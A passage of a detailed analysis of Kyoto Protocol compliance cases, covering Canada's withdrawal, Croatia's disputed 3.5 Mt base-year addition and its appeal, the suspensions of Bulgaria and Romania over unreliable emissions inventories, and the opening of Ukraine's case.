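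In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would leave the Protocol. Withdrawal took effect a year after formal notice, on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the first commitment period. Emissions had fallen to around 700 Mt a year after the 2008 recession, so Canada's final excess over its target was probably closer to 25 per cent than to the 34 per cent the Round Table had projected. Over five years, that is still about 700 million units.

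The Branch never ruled on the excess because it could not do so while Canada was a party. A country on course to miss its target had not yet broken it, and could in principle buy every missing unit at the end. The inventory for 2012 was not due until April 2014, and the extra hundred days for buying units could begin only after reviewers had examined it. Until that point the Compliance Committee could offer at most an early warning from the Facilitative Branch, which in October 2008 was still discussing how to provide one.

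If Canada had stayed in the Protocol and bought no emission units, the 1.3 penalty would have come to about 900 million. But Canada had already said it would not accept a target for the second period, so there would have been no assigned amount to deduct them from.

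## Croatia, 2009–2012: a dispute over 3.5 million tonnes

Croatia was the first country to dispute an emissions figure with the Enforcement Branch. It had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions to account for power stations elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia, and the expert review team concluded that the rules did not allow this. Both sides agreed exactly on what Croatia had actually emitted in 1990. The parties to the UN climate convention had allowed Croatia to add the extra tonnes, and the dispute was over whether that permission also applied under the Kyoto Protocol.

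### Power stations in other republics

Yugoslavia ran a single electricity system for its six republics and built its coal-fired power stations near the mines. None of those mines were in Croatia, so Croatia invested in stations in Serbia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina and received electricity from them under long-term contracts. UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) reproduces papers in which Croatian officials put the resulting emissions at about 4.2 Mt.

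An inventory covers only the fuel burned inside a country's borders, so these tonnes belonged to the republics where the stations stood. After Croatia became independent in 1991, any fossil-fuelled replacements it built would add to its emissions, but its 1990 level did not include the original stations. Other former communist countries had asked for an earlier base year, from before their industries collapsed. That would not have helped Croatia, because the stations had been outside its territory in earlier years too.

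The officials sometimes overstated the point. They wrote in the appeal that fossil-fuelled stations in Croatia generated only 27 per cent of the electricity used there in 1990, and that the rest came from other republics. But a chart in the same document also shows Croatian hydroelectric stations, so other republics must have supplied less than 73 per cent.

Croatia first asked for special treatment in 2001. It wanted a 1990 level of 39.4 Mt, according to UNFCCC's *Draft conclusions proposed by the Chair* (2002). The Conference of the Parties (COP), which governs the Convention, agreed to less. Decision 7/CP.12, adopted in Nairobi on 17 November 2006, let Croatia add 3.5 Mt to the 31.7 Mt that its inventory then showed for 1990. The COP acted under Article 4, paragraph 6, of the Convention, which allows "a certain degree of flexibility" to countries moving to a market economy.

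The wording of the decision caused the later dispute. The decision allowed Croatia to add the tonnes for its commitments "under Article 4, paragraph 2, of the Convention" but did not mention the Kyoto Protocol, which Croatia had not yet ratified. By Croatia's account, the European Union's delegation remarked after the decision was adopted that Croatia could not use the addition to meet a Kyoto target. Croatia ratified the Protocol five months later.

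### What the addition was worth

Croatia's Kyoto target was 95 per cent of its base-year emissions. Adding 3.5 million tonnes to the base year was therefore worth 3.5 × 0.95 × 5, or 16.625 million units, over the five-year commitment period. That was about half of what the country emitted in a year.

Reviewers visited Zagreb in October 2008. They found several categories in which Croatia's methods might have overstated its base-year emissions, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Croatia* (2009). Croatian officials sent revised estimates in four rounds, the last in June 2009, covering sources from coke oven gas to cement. A few estimates rose, and the one for methane from industrial wastewater doubled, but total emissions for 1990 fell from 32.5 Mt to 31.3 Mt. The reviewers accepted the new total and recommended no adjustments.

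| | Croatia's initial report | Croatia after corrections | Review team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 (tonnes) | 32,527,325 | 31,321,790 | 31,321,790 |
| Addition under decision 7/CP.12 (tonnes) | 3,500,000 | 3,500,000 | none |
| Assigned amount (units) | 171,129,792 | 165,403,503 | 148,778,503 |

Croatia lost 5.7 million units through the corrections, which it did not dispute. The remaining difference between Croatia's figure and the reviewers' was exactly 16,625,000 units, all from the addition.

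The reviewers were broadly satisfied with everything else. Croatia's registry was not ready when they visited, as Canada's had not been a year earlier. But it completed its tests in April 2009, four months before the review report came out, so the delay never became a question of implementation.

The addition decided whether Croatia's target looked achievable. Croatia's 2007 emissions of 32.4 Mt were 2 per cent below its annual limit with the addition and 8.8 per cent above the limit without it. In October 2009, officials forecast that without the addition Croatia would exceed its assigned amount by 21 to 25 Mt over the five years. The 1.3 penalty would raise that to about 30 Mt, almost a full year's emissions. Even with the addition, the forecast implies an excess of roughly 4 to 8 Mt, which supports Croatia's assurance that it would have no surplus to sell. But the forecast was probably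 too high because it used inventories that ended in 2007, before the recession.

### From Zagreb to the Branch

The reviewers' report of 26 August 2009 listed two questions of implementation, one about Croatia's assigned amount and the other about its commitment period reserve. Croatia had calculated the reserve from the assigned amount, so the answer to the first question settled the second. The reviewers stressed that they had made a technical assessment and could not address issues outside their mandate. But they had already made a legal judgement by concluding that the addition was "not in accordance with" Article 3 of the Protocol.

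The Branch then asked for technical advice, although the problem was almost entirely legal. It invited three experts, all from the team that had reviewed Croatia, and asked them to describe the problem "from the perspective of a technical expert". UNFCCC's *Expert advice* (2009) lists one vote against the invitation, from Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who had chaired the Kyoto negotiations, but does not give his reasons. Only one of the experts gave advice at the meeting.

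The Branch heard Croatia's case in Bangkok on 11 October 2009 and adopted its preliminary finding by consensus two days later. It confirmed the finding on 26 November, a month before Croatia would have become eligible by default. Nine members, including Estrada-Oyuela, voted in favour, and Oleg Shamanov abstained. The Branch declared Croatia in non-compliance, suspended it from the market mechanisms and asked for a plan within three months.

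### The Branch's reading of Article 3

Article 3 of the Protocol sets the emissions targets, and two of its paragraphs make allowances for countries in transition to a market economy.

Paragraph 5 allows a base year other than 1990 in two cases. Countries whose base year "was established pursuant to decision 9/CP.2" must use the same one under the Protocol. That 1996 COP decision let Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania use years between 1985 and 1989. Any other transition country that had not yet submitted its first national communication, a periodic report on its climate policy, could notify the CMP that it intended to use "an historical base year or period other than 1990", and the CMP would decide whether to accept.

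Paragraph 6 requires the CMP to allow transition countries some flexibility, but only in commitments "other than those under this Article".

In the decision published by the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee, the Branch concluded from these two paragraphs that Croatia had no basis for the addition. Paragraph 6 did not apply, because an emissions target is a commitment under Article 3. Paragraph 5 lets a country change its base year, but Croatia had kept 1990 and changed the amount. The COP's permission was not a basis either, because the COP and the CMP were "two distinct decision-making bodies". The Branch did not accept that a COP decision applied under the Protocol merely because every party to the Protocol was also a party to the Convention.

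The Branch did not explain why the two bodies should be kept apart, but there is a good reason. Article 13 of the Protocol reserves decisions under it to its own parties, and the United States belonged to the COP but had never ratified the Protocol. If the COP could change a Kyoto target, the United States would have had a say in how strict other countries' targets were without being bound by one itself.

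The weak point in the Branch's reasoning is its advice to Croatia. It twice suggested that Croatia take its circumstances to the CMP, and it based its conclusion partly on "the absence of a decision of the CMP". But on the Branch's own reading, neither paragraph gave the CMP power to add tonnes to a base year. Croatia could not switch to a different base year either, because it had long since submitted its first national communication. So either the CMP could grant the request under some other authority, which the Branch did not name, or Croatia needed a treaty amendment.

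### Croatia's case for reading the treaties together

Croatia's best argument is that the Kyoto targets were a stronger version of the commitments for which the COP had given it extra tonnes in decision 7/CP.12. Under those commitments, in Article 4, paragraph 2, of the Convention, industrialised countries were to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 the COP judged this inadequate and, in the Berlin Mandate, opened negotiations to strengthen it. Those negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol, whose preamble refers to the mandate.

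The timing also supports Croatia's case. In 2006 the Convention's own target date was already six years past, and it is hard to see what practical use a higher 1990 figure had except under Kyoto. The Branch wrote in its final decision that the COP's permission had "ongoing relevance" to commitments under the Convention, but did not say what that relevance was. In its later appeal, Croatia called the permission "literally meaningless" if it did not apply to the first commitment period.

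This shows that the decision had little use under the Convention alone. It is weaker evidence that the parties meant it to apply under the Protocol, because they had previously written a decision that did so explicitly. The allowance that the COP adopted in 2001, designed for Iceland, refers to the first commitment period and to assigned amounts, while decision 7/CP.12 mentions neither. The EU delegation's remark suggests that a more explicit text would not have won consensus, and that the parties may have agreed on the wording because it left Kyoto out.

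The remark also weakens two of Croatia's other arguments. Officials said a separate CMP decision would be pointless because every party to the Protocol had already agreed to the addition in the COP. But if the EU had agreed on the understanding that the addition did not apply to Kyoto, its members had not agreed to what Croatia now claimed. The officials also called the COP decision a crucial precondition for ratifying the Protocol, but Croatia ratified it knowing that a large group of parties read the decision differently.

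Croatia had a more technical argument from paragraph 5 itself, which covers base years established "pursuant to" decision 9/CP.2. That decision listed four countries, but it also invited further requests from transition countries and required them to explain "the nature of this flexibility", giving a different base year as only one example. Croatia had made such a request, and the preamble of decision 7/CP.12 recalls decision 9/CP.2. On this reading, Croatia belonged with the original four.

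This is a possible reading of "pursuant to", and the Branch did not explain why it preferred the narrower one. But this reading still requires "base year or period" to cover an amount of emissions, while the rest of the paragraph is about years.

Croatia replied that the Branch should have interpreted the Protocol by its purpose, which was to give each country a fair starting point, rather than rely on grammar. Both sides cited Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which calls for the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. It does not rank purpose above wording. The Branch said only that it had followed this rule and was "not persuaded" that it needed another method.

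Some of the remaining arguments were much weaker. Croatia cited provisions that tell countries and reviewers to follow "relevant decisions" of the COP, but those provisions govern how countries prepare inventories and how reviewers examine them. Croatia also argued that the Branch had no authority to interpret paragraph 5, but in the same submission it asked the Branch to interpret that paragraph in its favour.

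### Slovenia, Iceland and equal treatment

Five other transition countries had base years earlier than 1990, and Iceland had an allowance of its own. According to Croatia, the CMP had never confirmed any of these arrangements, and no reviewer had objected. Croatian officials calculated that the earlier base years had raised the other countries' starting levels by 9 to 23 per cent, while the 3.5 Mt raised Croatia's by 11 per cent. By these figures, Croatia's increase was not unusually large.

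The original four can be set aside, because paragraph 5 cites their decision by number. Slovenia is the difficult example. In November 1998, almost a year after the parties adopted the Protocol, the COP allowed Slovenia to use 1986 as its base year. On the Branch's reading, Slovenia was therefore not one of the four and should have needed the CMP's acceptance. By Croatia's account, Slovenia never sought it, and its reviewers simply noted that its base year under the Protocol was 1986.

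Iceland's allowance, by contrast, let a small country report carbon dioxide from a single large industrial project separately, up to an average of 1.6 Mt a year. The country could leave these emissions out of its national total to the extent that including them would put it over its assigned amount. The project had to use renewable energy and the best available technology, and the country could not sell the units it saved.

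Croatia wrongly described this as permission to add 1.6 Mt to Iceland's base year, which did not change. Its point about authority was stronger. The COP had granted the allowance, and everyone treated it as valid under Kyoto even though no article of the Protocol mentioned it. The cases may differ because in 2001 the Protocol was not yet in force and the CMP did not exist, so only the COP could prepare the Protocol's rules. By November 2006 the CMP was already meeting.

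The Branch's answer changed between its two decisions. In October it addressed the substance, noting that neither the Slovenian nor the Icelandic decision had allowed a country to add tonnes to a base year. In November it said that the question of whether and how those decisions applied under the Protocol was "not before the enforcement branch", and that it had no mandate to decide whether the review guidelines and their application ensured equal treatment.

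This was correct as a statement of powers, since nobody had raised a question of implementation about Slovenia or Iceland. After the Greek case, the Branch had passed concerns about the consistency of reviews to the full Compliance Committee, which suggests that its members thought the subject belonged there.

But Croatia had cited Slovenia's treatment only as evidence of what paragraph 5 meant, and a body that interprets a treaty can consider how the parties have applied it without ruling on any of them. The Vienna Convention provides for such evidence when the practice "establishes the agreement of the parties" about interpretation. Croatia left out that condition when it paraphrased the rule, and no one had shown such an agreement. Still, years without an objection to Slovenia's base year were at least relevant, and the Branch should have addressed the argument.

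Dealing with it would probably not have changed the result. At most, Slovenia's case suggests that the COP could approve a different historical year without the CMP. Croatia needed to go further and add an amount to its base-year emissions, which no transition country had done. The Branch had the better answer in October but weakened it in November by falling back on the limits of its mandate.

The rules also fixed assigned amounts once they were recorded, so unequal treatment could not be remedied by correcting other countries' amounts. If Slovenia's reviewers had been too lenient, the Branch could have treated Croatia equally only by repeating the mistake. The reviewers had said that matters beyond a technical assessment were outside their mandate, and the Branch declined to address how reviewers treated different countries, so only the CMP could consider Croatia's complaint.

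### The only appeal

Croatia appealed to the CMP on 14 January 2010, one day before its deadline, which was 45 days after it received the decision. No other country ever appealed a decision of the Branch.

Croatia could appeal only on the ground that it had been denied due process, but most of its appeal repeated its arguments about treaty interpretation and equal treatment, which were objections to the outcome. Only two of its complaints were clearly about procedure.

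The first concerned the EU delegation's remark. Croatia argued that the Branch had relied on it without explaining its significance or giving Croatia a chance to respond in writing. The Branch cited the record of that session in a footnote to its final decision but not in its preliminary finding, so Croatia could not have answered the citation beforehand. But the remark could hardly have surprised Croatia, which also wrote that the Branch had mentioned it on several earlier occasions. Croatia's own paper of October 2009 had discussed the EU's concerns.

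The second complaint was about Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member of the Branch, who had been in the EU delegation in Nairobi. He took part in the discussions that led to the preliminary finding. The Committee's rules required members to avoid "any real or apparent conflicts of interest", and he does appear to have had one, since he had represented one side of the argument in 2006. The effect was probably small, because he was not among the nine people who adopted the preliminary finding and is not listed as taking part in the final decision.

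It was also unclear whether the CMP could hear the appeal, because the right of appeal covered only decisions relating to Article 3, paragraph 1, the duty to keep emissions within the assigned amount. The Branch had found a breach of paragraphs 7 and 8, which say how to calculate that amount, and of the accounting rules. The section of the compliance procedures on the Branch's powers lists emissions targets separately from reporting and eligibility, which suggests that Croatia's case fell outside the right of appeal. In Croatia's favour, a decision that removes 16.6 million units from a country's limit plainly relates to its duty to stay within that limit. The secretariat put the appeal on the CMP's agenda and invited the parties to consider it, but nobody ever ruled on whether the CMP could hear it.

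Croatia asked the CMP either to confirm that decision 7/CP.12 applied under the Protocol or to override the Branch and send the case back with an instruction to drop it. The first request was close to what the Branch had suggested, and amounted to asking the parties to make a new rule. The second needed the support of three quarters of the parties present and voting, so if all of the roughly 190 parties had voted, 48 votes against would have defeated it. The procedures allowed the CMP to send a case back but did not mention instructions, so the Branch might have been free to reach the same result again.

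The CMP first took up the appeal at its session in Cancún, which opened on 29 November 2010, more than ten months after Croatia had lodged it. The parties did not finish considering it and moved it to the following year's agenda. Governments that preferred not to vote against Croatia or the Branch could postpone the matter, and each postponement kept Croatia suspended, as rejecting the appeal would have.

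The CMP was nevertheless the right place for Croatia's underlying request, because the governments that agreed the targets should decide whether a country gets extra units when its power stations end up abroad. Those governments were much less suited to deciding whether a member's past job had compromised a hearing, since the delegation in question had represented several of them. Croatia raised both questions in the same appeal, and neither was answered.

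The Croatian government decided on 21 June 2011 to withdraw its appeal, and the secretariat received the minister's letter on 4 August, according to UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011). The minister gave no reason. EU accession may well have played a part, since Croatia finished negotiating its entry nine days after that decision and the EU had opposed Croatia's reading from the start. Suspension had also become a practical problem, because Croatia expected to exceed its limit and could not buy units to cover the excess. At its next session, in Durban, the CMP took note of the withdrawal and closed the item.

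### Settlement by letter

Croatia's plan for returning to compliance had been due on 2 March 2010. The Branch had asked for a plan that calculated the assigned amount according to the Branch's reading of the Protocol, so by submitting one Croatia would have conceded the point it was appealing. Croatia sent the plan on 11 November 2011, more than twenty months late, with a request for reinstatement. The plan's only measure was that Croatia would write a letter withdrawing its disagreement with the review team.

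The Branch considered this within a week. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee, the members found that the plan did not meet all the formal requirements but that the measure should solve the problem. They suggested that Croatia write to the secretariat asking it to record the reviewers' figures, and that the secretariat write back to confirm it had done so. They kept the request for reinstatement open in the meantime.

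Croatia sent a revised plan and the letter on 27 December, and the secretariat confirmed the change on 30 December. Croatia's recorded assigned amount became 148,778,503 units, the figure the reviewers had calculated in August 2009. The Branch restored Croatia's eligibility by consensus on 8 February 2012.

The suspension had lasted 804 days, almost four times as long as Greece's. Unlike Greece, which had to wait for a review visit, Croatia could have ended its suspension with a letter at almost any time. Nearly all of the delay came from Croatia's appeal and its refusal to give up the 3.5 Mt.

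## Bulgaria and Romania, 2010–2012: inventories judged unreliable

While Croatia's appeal was pending before the CMP, the Enforcement Branch again had to decide whether it could rely on a country's national system, as it had with Greece. In Greece, reviewers had worried about what might happen after a handover to new compilers. Bulgaria's handover had taken place more than two years before reviewers arrived, so they could examine the new compilers' work. They concluded that the country could not prepare a dependable inventory, and a year later another team reached the same conclusion about Romania.

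Both countries also had more to lose than Greece and Croatia, which had never been eligible to trade when the Branch suspended them. Bulgaria and Romania had completed their initial reviews without a question of implementation, so they could already trade, and their emissions had fallen so far since the 1980s that they had large surpluses to sell.

The dates below come from the decisions of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee and, for Romania's plan and reinstatement, from the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*.

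| Step | Bulgaria | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat received the question | 9 March 2010 | 11 May 2011 |
| Branch decided to proceed | 31 March 2010 | 27 May 2011 |
| Preliminary finding | 12 May 2010 | 8 July 2011 |
| Country's further submission | 16 June 2010 | 11 August 2011 |
| Final decision and suspension | 28 June 2010 | 27 August 2011 |
| Plan | 12 August 2010, revised 1 October | 3 November 2011 |
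| Reinstatement | 4 February 2011 | 13 July 2012 |
| Length of suspension | 221 days | 321 days |

In both cases the Branch adopted its preliminary finding exactly six weeks after deciding to proceed, the most time the expedited procedure allowed.

### Figures without an explanation

Until 2007, an outside company, the Energy Institute, compiled Bulgaria's inventories under yearly contracts. It prepared eighteen of them, according to the Ministry of Environment and Waters' *Written Submission from Bulgaria* (2010). The ministry then gave the work to its own Executive Environment Agency.

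The reviewers visited Sofia from 28 September to 3 October 2009 to examine the inventory for 1988 to 2007. UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the annual submission of Bulgaria* (2010) found that a single member of the agency's staff prepared the whole submission, with very little help in checking it. Only two of the eight institutions and departments in the national system had formal agreements to supply data and help with checks every year. The agency had a plan for quality control, but the reviewers saw little sign that anyone carried it out. Staff began backing up the archive during the review week, after the reviewers had asked about it.

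For energy use, which accounted for 73.8 per cent of Bulgaria's emissions, the agency had also inherited estimates for 1988 to 1996 without the data or methods behind them. It had applied its new procedure only to 2006 and 2007 because it lacked the staff to redo the earlier years. The breaks between methods were visible in the data. For example, the emission factor for road diesel (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of fuel) rose by 3.5 per cent between 1996 and 1997 and then stayed constant. Nobody could tell the reviewers whether such jumps reflected real changes.

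Changing methods partway through an emissions series was the most damaging kind of fault under the Protocol. Bulgaria also could no longer correct both the early and late figures, because its assigned amount, based on the 1988 figures, was already fixed.

The reviewers found many faults in single estimates, and most of them made emissions look lower than they were:

- For cement, the agency multiplied national output of clinker, the main ingredient, by a standard factor and got 1.90 Mt for 2007. The verified reports of the country's five plants under the EU emissions trading system, in which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit, came to 1.95 Mt.
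- For ammonia, which a single plant produced, the agency used a factor of 1.24 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product. The international guidelines recommended 1.5, and staff could not say where the lower figure came from.
- For nitric acid, also from a single plant, the agency used the lowest standard factor for plants of a certain type without knowing which type the plant was.
- For lime, it assumed that all producers made the variety with the lower emissions.
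- For iron and steel, about a third of the coke used to turn ore into metal was missing from the inventory.
- For buffalo manure, the tables stated that the nitrous oxide appeared under another heading, but the reviewers found that nobody had estimated it.

The agency had made no estimates for several other sources, including methane from unmanaged waste dumps and carbon dioxide from burning waste. It had also left out most changes in land use. Land converted to forest, for instance, appeared only for the base year and for 1990 and 1991. This problem was about to become more serious, because the inventory due on 15 April 2010 was the first in which countries had to report on new and cleared forests under the Protocol. The reviewers noted "with utmost concern" that Bulgaria had no method for doing so.

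Some of Bulgaria's explanations made matters worse. Its emission factors for lignite burned in power stations were above the range given by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose guidelines countries had to follow. Bulgaria attributed this to the low energy content of its lignite. The reviewers pointed out that the factor already measures carbon dioxide per unit of energy, so low energy content should make little difference.

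### From wrong estimates to a faulty system

The errors that can be calculated from the reviewers' figures were small. Using the higher values for cement and ammonia would have added roughly 0.17 Mt, or about 0.2 per cent, to 2007 emissions of 75.8 Mt. But the agency's estimate of carbon dioxide from fuel was 3.5 per cent, or nearly 2 Mt, higher when it worked from the country's total fuel supply than when it added up the fuel burned by each group of users. The missing coke may explain part of the difference.

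Bulgaria's commitment period reserve depended on its inventory, so understating annual emissions by 2 Mt would have let it sell about 10 million more units. Even so, it was unlikely to sell units it needed. Its target, 8 per cent below the base year, allowed it to emit more than 120 Mt a year, and no correction the reviewers suggested would have come close to closing the gap between that limit and its reported emissions.

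The reviewers therefore based their case on the causes of the errors, since the size of the errors could not have supported it. For ammonia and steel, the agency was using factors that it could not explain, and for nitric acid it had chosen a factor without knowing the plant. The cement estimate is more damning. Staff had compared their figure with the companies' verified reports and seen that it was 3 per cent too low, but they left it in the inventory and did not mention the difference in their report. The check had found the error, but nothing in the system required anyone to act on it. The reviewers found no evidence that any internal check had led to a correction before the agency submitted the inventory.

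An estimate that nobody can explain also casts doubt on the estimates around it. The six-person review team had a week in Sofia and could test only some of the figures. If one compiler had typed and pasted the data by hand, with no one checking, the reviewers had reason to expect similar mistakes in the figures they had not tested. The agency had already corrected one such mistake in the same inventory, in the railway fuel data for 1997, which had been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

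Reviewers found faults in every inventory, which weakens this inference. Greece's reviewers had replaced six of its estimates and still called the inventory generally accurate. The difference seems to be that Greek compilers could describe their methods, even those the reviewers rejected, while the Bulgarian agency often could not. But the rules did not specify how many faults, or how large, amounted to a faulty system, so the decision depended on each review team's judgement.

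The Branch also argued that earlier reviewers had consistently asked for substantial improvements. Part of that evidence is weaker than it looks. UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the greenhouse gas inventories of Bulgaria* (2009), which covered the two previous inventories, came out on 31 March 2009, thirteen days before Bulgaria submitted its next inventory. Even if officials had seen a draft, they had little time to act on it. Recommendations from the initial review carry more weight, because Bulgaria had much longer to follow them.

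### Bulgaria's defence

Bulgaria did not dispute the faults. At the hearing on 10 May 2010 its representatives acknowledged problems with institutions and staff competence, which they put down to a lack of money and people. Their defence was that the government elected in July 2009 was already repairing the system. The ministry's written submission described the following:

- new agreements with the National Statistical Institute and the agriculture ministry, which would now help to choose methods and check estimates as well as supply data;
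- orders that named the experts responsible for each sector, the latest issued five days before the submission;
- a ministry climate department with six more staff, ten in all;
- training by Austria's Federal Environment Agency from December 2009;
- a finished project on forests and land use, whose results went into the April 2010 inventory;
- three unfinished projects, one of which would recalculate the whole series from the base year onwards.

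The ministry had also hired the Energy Institute to prepare the final version of the 2010 inventory. The institute had compiled the old figures and presumably knew how it had done so, but an inventory finished by an outside company did not show that the agency's own staff could produce one.

The reviewers already knew of most of these measures when they published their report, but kept the question open because three of the four projects would finish too late for the April 2010 inventory. The Branch invited three experts, one of them from the review team. They advised that Bulgaria had not acted on many earlier recommendations and that reviewers would have to visit again. They also predicted that significant improvements would not be evident until the review of the 2011 inventory.

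The members wrote that Bulgaria's commitment had impressed them, but they found the country in non-compliance. They said they could assess its system only through another visit, together with a review of an inventory the system had produced. They had set the same test for Greece, and Bulgaria could not meet it with any document sent in the next few weeks. The environment minister, Nona Karadzhova, seems to have understood this. On 13 May, the day after the preliminary finding, she said there was no chance of a reversal, according to Energia.gr's *Bulgaria Suspended from CO2 Emissions Trading*.

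Bulgaria nevertheless sent a further submission in June, with an improvement plan that set priorities and deadlines for each sector. It also asked the Branch to delete or revise the experts' prediction about 2011. Reviewers would not examine the 2011 inventory until late that year, so a Branch that took the prediction literally might have kept Bulgaria suspended for well over a year. The members kept the prediction but added that the advice did not prevent Bulgaria from applying for reinstatement whenever it saw fit. They confirmed their finding by consensus on 28 June.

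Bulgaria (2010) protested in August that the Branch had ignored the improvements made since the review visit. It argued that the expedited procedure gave a country no real opportunity to prove its progress, and asked for more time between the preliminary finding and the final decision. Its representatives had first raised this point at the 28 June meeting, but the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee declined to consider it because it was not in the written submission.

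Bulgaria was right that its June submission could hardly have changed the result. But it had known about the problems since the reviewers questioned it on 3 October 2009, almost nine months before the suspension. A longer interval before the final decision would also have created a risk for others, since a country stayed eligible until then and could keep selling units based on accounts the Branch had already found unreliable. Sending reviewers back sooner would have addressed Bulgaria's complaint without that risk, but the Branch did not control their schedule.

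### What the second visit had to confirm

Bulgaria was suspended for 221 days. Reviewers returned to Sofia on 4 October, 98 days into the suspension, and published their report 56 days later, on 29 November. The Branch then took another 67 days to decide. The plan Bulgaria had to submit had little effect on this timetable. The Branch found the first version incomplete in September, and in October it postponed judging the revised version until it had the reviewers' report.

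The reviewers had to confirm that the institutional, legal and procedural arrangements worked, and that the staff were competent to plan, prepare and manage an inventory every year. They confirmed both points and raised no question of implementation. The government ordinance that made the arrangements official had come into force on 21 September, only thirteen days before the reviewers arrived. IISD's *UNFCCC Publishes Bulgaria's GHG Inventory Report* (2010) reported that they found the inventory complete and generally in line with the reporting guidelines.

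In its decision of 4 February 2011, the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee recorded its members' unease about this verdict. Bulgaria had resubmitted parts of the inventory many times before, during and after the visit. It had made many recalculations at the reviewers' request without documenting the reasons for them. As a result, the figures in its report did not match those in its tables. Members wondered whether such a system could deliver on time. The two lead reviewers replied that the recalculations reflected better methods and data, and that Bulgaria's quick responses showed its improved capacity.

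Both readings are plausible. In 2009 the agency had recalculated some estimates but lacked the staff to redo most of its earlier energy figures, so recalculating on this scale was progress. But a system that corrects its estimates only when reviewers ask still depends on those reviewers, who would not visit Sofia every year.

Members also worried that Bulgaria's system relied heavily on short-term contracts. Greece had satisfied them with a five-year contract and a plan for its own staff to learn the work. Bulgaria promised only to hire the same consultants for another two years. The Branch accepted this and restored Bulgaria's eligibility by consensus, although it noted that Bulgaria had not yet carried out all the measures in its plan.

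The members' sharpest criticism was of the reviewers, whose report described unresolved problems without explaining why they did not amount to a question of implementation. The Branch warned that review teams could read the rule differently and so disagree about when they had to list a problem, and it called the issue systemic and urgent. The inference from faulty estimates to a faulty system therefore looks less secure than it did in 2010, since a stricter team might have opened a second case on the same facts. Either the experts' prediction about 2011 was wrong, or the second team was more lenient than the first.

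### Romania

The Romanian case arose from the inventory submitted in 2010. According to the Climate Litigation Database, reviewers found that the national system "did not operate fully" in line with its required functions, the same wording reviewers had used for Bulgaria. Bulgaria's faulty inventory ended with 2007, but Romania's included 2008, the first year of the commitment period, so any understatement for that year would directly reduce the number of units Romania had to surrender.

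The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee issued its *Preliminary Finding* (2011) against Romania on 8 July. Romania sent a further submission on 11 August, and the committee's Enforcement Branch confirmed the finding on 27 August. According to Romania Insider's *Romania, suspended from trading CO2 rights*, the country's environment ministry then announced that it would prepare a revised inventory, submit it to the UNFCCC and ask for reinstatement on the basis of the evaluation.

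The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision on the Review and Assessment of the Plan* records that the Branch required a plan as well as a better inventory. Romania submitted its plan on 3 November, more than three weeks early, but remained suspended for another eight months.

Romania's suspension lasted a hundred days longer than Bulgaria's, and the timing of the decisions may explain part of the difference. The decisions on Greece and Bulgaria came in spring or early summer, and reviewers visited Athens and Sofia that autumn. Romania's came at the end of August, which left little time to prepare for that autumn's reviews. Romania, too, still had work to do when the Branch restored its eligibility in July 2012. The ministry said then that it would keep improving the system and expected a request for the next progress report in 2013, according to AFP's *Romania to resume trading carbon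 emission rights* (2012).

### What the sellers lost

Energia.gr, citing the newspaper Dnevnik, reported that the Bulgarian government had expected to earn €250 million from selling units in 2010. AFP (2011) put the surplus that the suspension kept off the market at 40 million units a year. The two figures are consistent if each unit sold for €6.25. AFP's figure is also close to the surplus implied by Bulgaria's own inventory, which is somewhat more than 45 million tonnes a year.

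The €250 million was revenue the government hoped to earn, more than money it lost. In May 2010 parliament had not yet passed the law allowing the government to sell its surplus, so Bulgaria might have sold little that year anyway. It also kept the units and could offer them for sale once it was reinstated. By the government's own expectations, 221 days without sales delayed about €150 million of revenue. How much of that was lost depended on whether demand and prices held up until 2011, and having just been through an enforcement case, Bulgaria was in a weak position to bargain.

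Romania faced the same uncertainty for longer and nearer the end of the commitment period. Ukraine, a much larger seller, lost access the same year.

Companies also lost access, through no fault of their own. At the time, each allowance in the EU emissions trading system was a Kyoto unit with an added EU label. When a Bulgarian factory sold an allowance to a company in Germany, a Kyoto unit moved from one national registry to another, which suspension prohibited. A company could still hand over allowances to its own government to cover its emissions, because those units never left the country. Suspension therefore mainly harmed companies that had spare allowances to sell abroad or needed to buy them there.

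Bulgaria had given 132 installations their allowances in April 2010, two months before the suspension. These installations included the cement plants, whose verified emissions data were better than the figure in the national inventory. In effect, the Branch shut these companies out of the European market because the state had not used the data they had already reported.

Austria, Denmark and the Netherlands also had an interest, because they had agreed to buy the credits from six joint implementation projects in Bulgaria. The ministry expected the projects to save almost 2 million tonnes. In April 2010 Bulgaria had approved rules for the quicker of two ways to issue such credits, in which the host country verifies the savings itself. Only a fully eligible country could use this method, so from June the buyers had to wait for Bulgaria's reinstatement or use the slower international procedure.

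## Ukraine, 2011–2012: suspending a large seller of emission units

By 2008 Ukraine was emitting less than half as much as in 1990, but its Kyoto target allowed it to emit the full 1990 amount. No country the Enforcement Branch had previously suspended had a surplus of comparable size.

The reviewers whose work led to the case put Ukraine's emissions at 928.1 Mt in 1990 and 427.8 Mt in 2008, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the individual review of the annual submission of Ukraine* (2011). They considered the fall reasonable because the economic crisis of the 1990s had cut industrial output and demand for electricity and heat. If emissions had stayed at the 2008 level, Ukraine would have had about 500 million units to spare each year, or 2.5 billion over the commitment period. These figures are approximate because the secretariat had already fixed Ukraine's assigned amount using a slightly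 different estimate for 1990.

Bulgaria's surplus was about 45 million units a year. Canada's shortfall was probably around 700 million units over five years, and covering it would have taken less than a third of what Ukraine had to sell. Ukraine could have sold nearly all of its surplus at once, because the commitment period reserve it had to keep was five times its latest inventory, or 2.14 billion units.

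Ukraine was already selling emission units, and *Written Submission from Ukraine* (Government of Ukraine, 2011) lists the proceeds as one of two sources of money for preparing its emissions inventory, along with a state environmental fund. Ukraine also hosted joint implementation projects, whose credits it could transfer to foreign investors.

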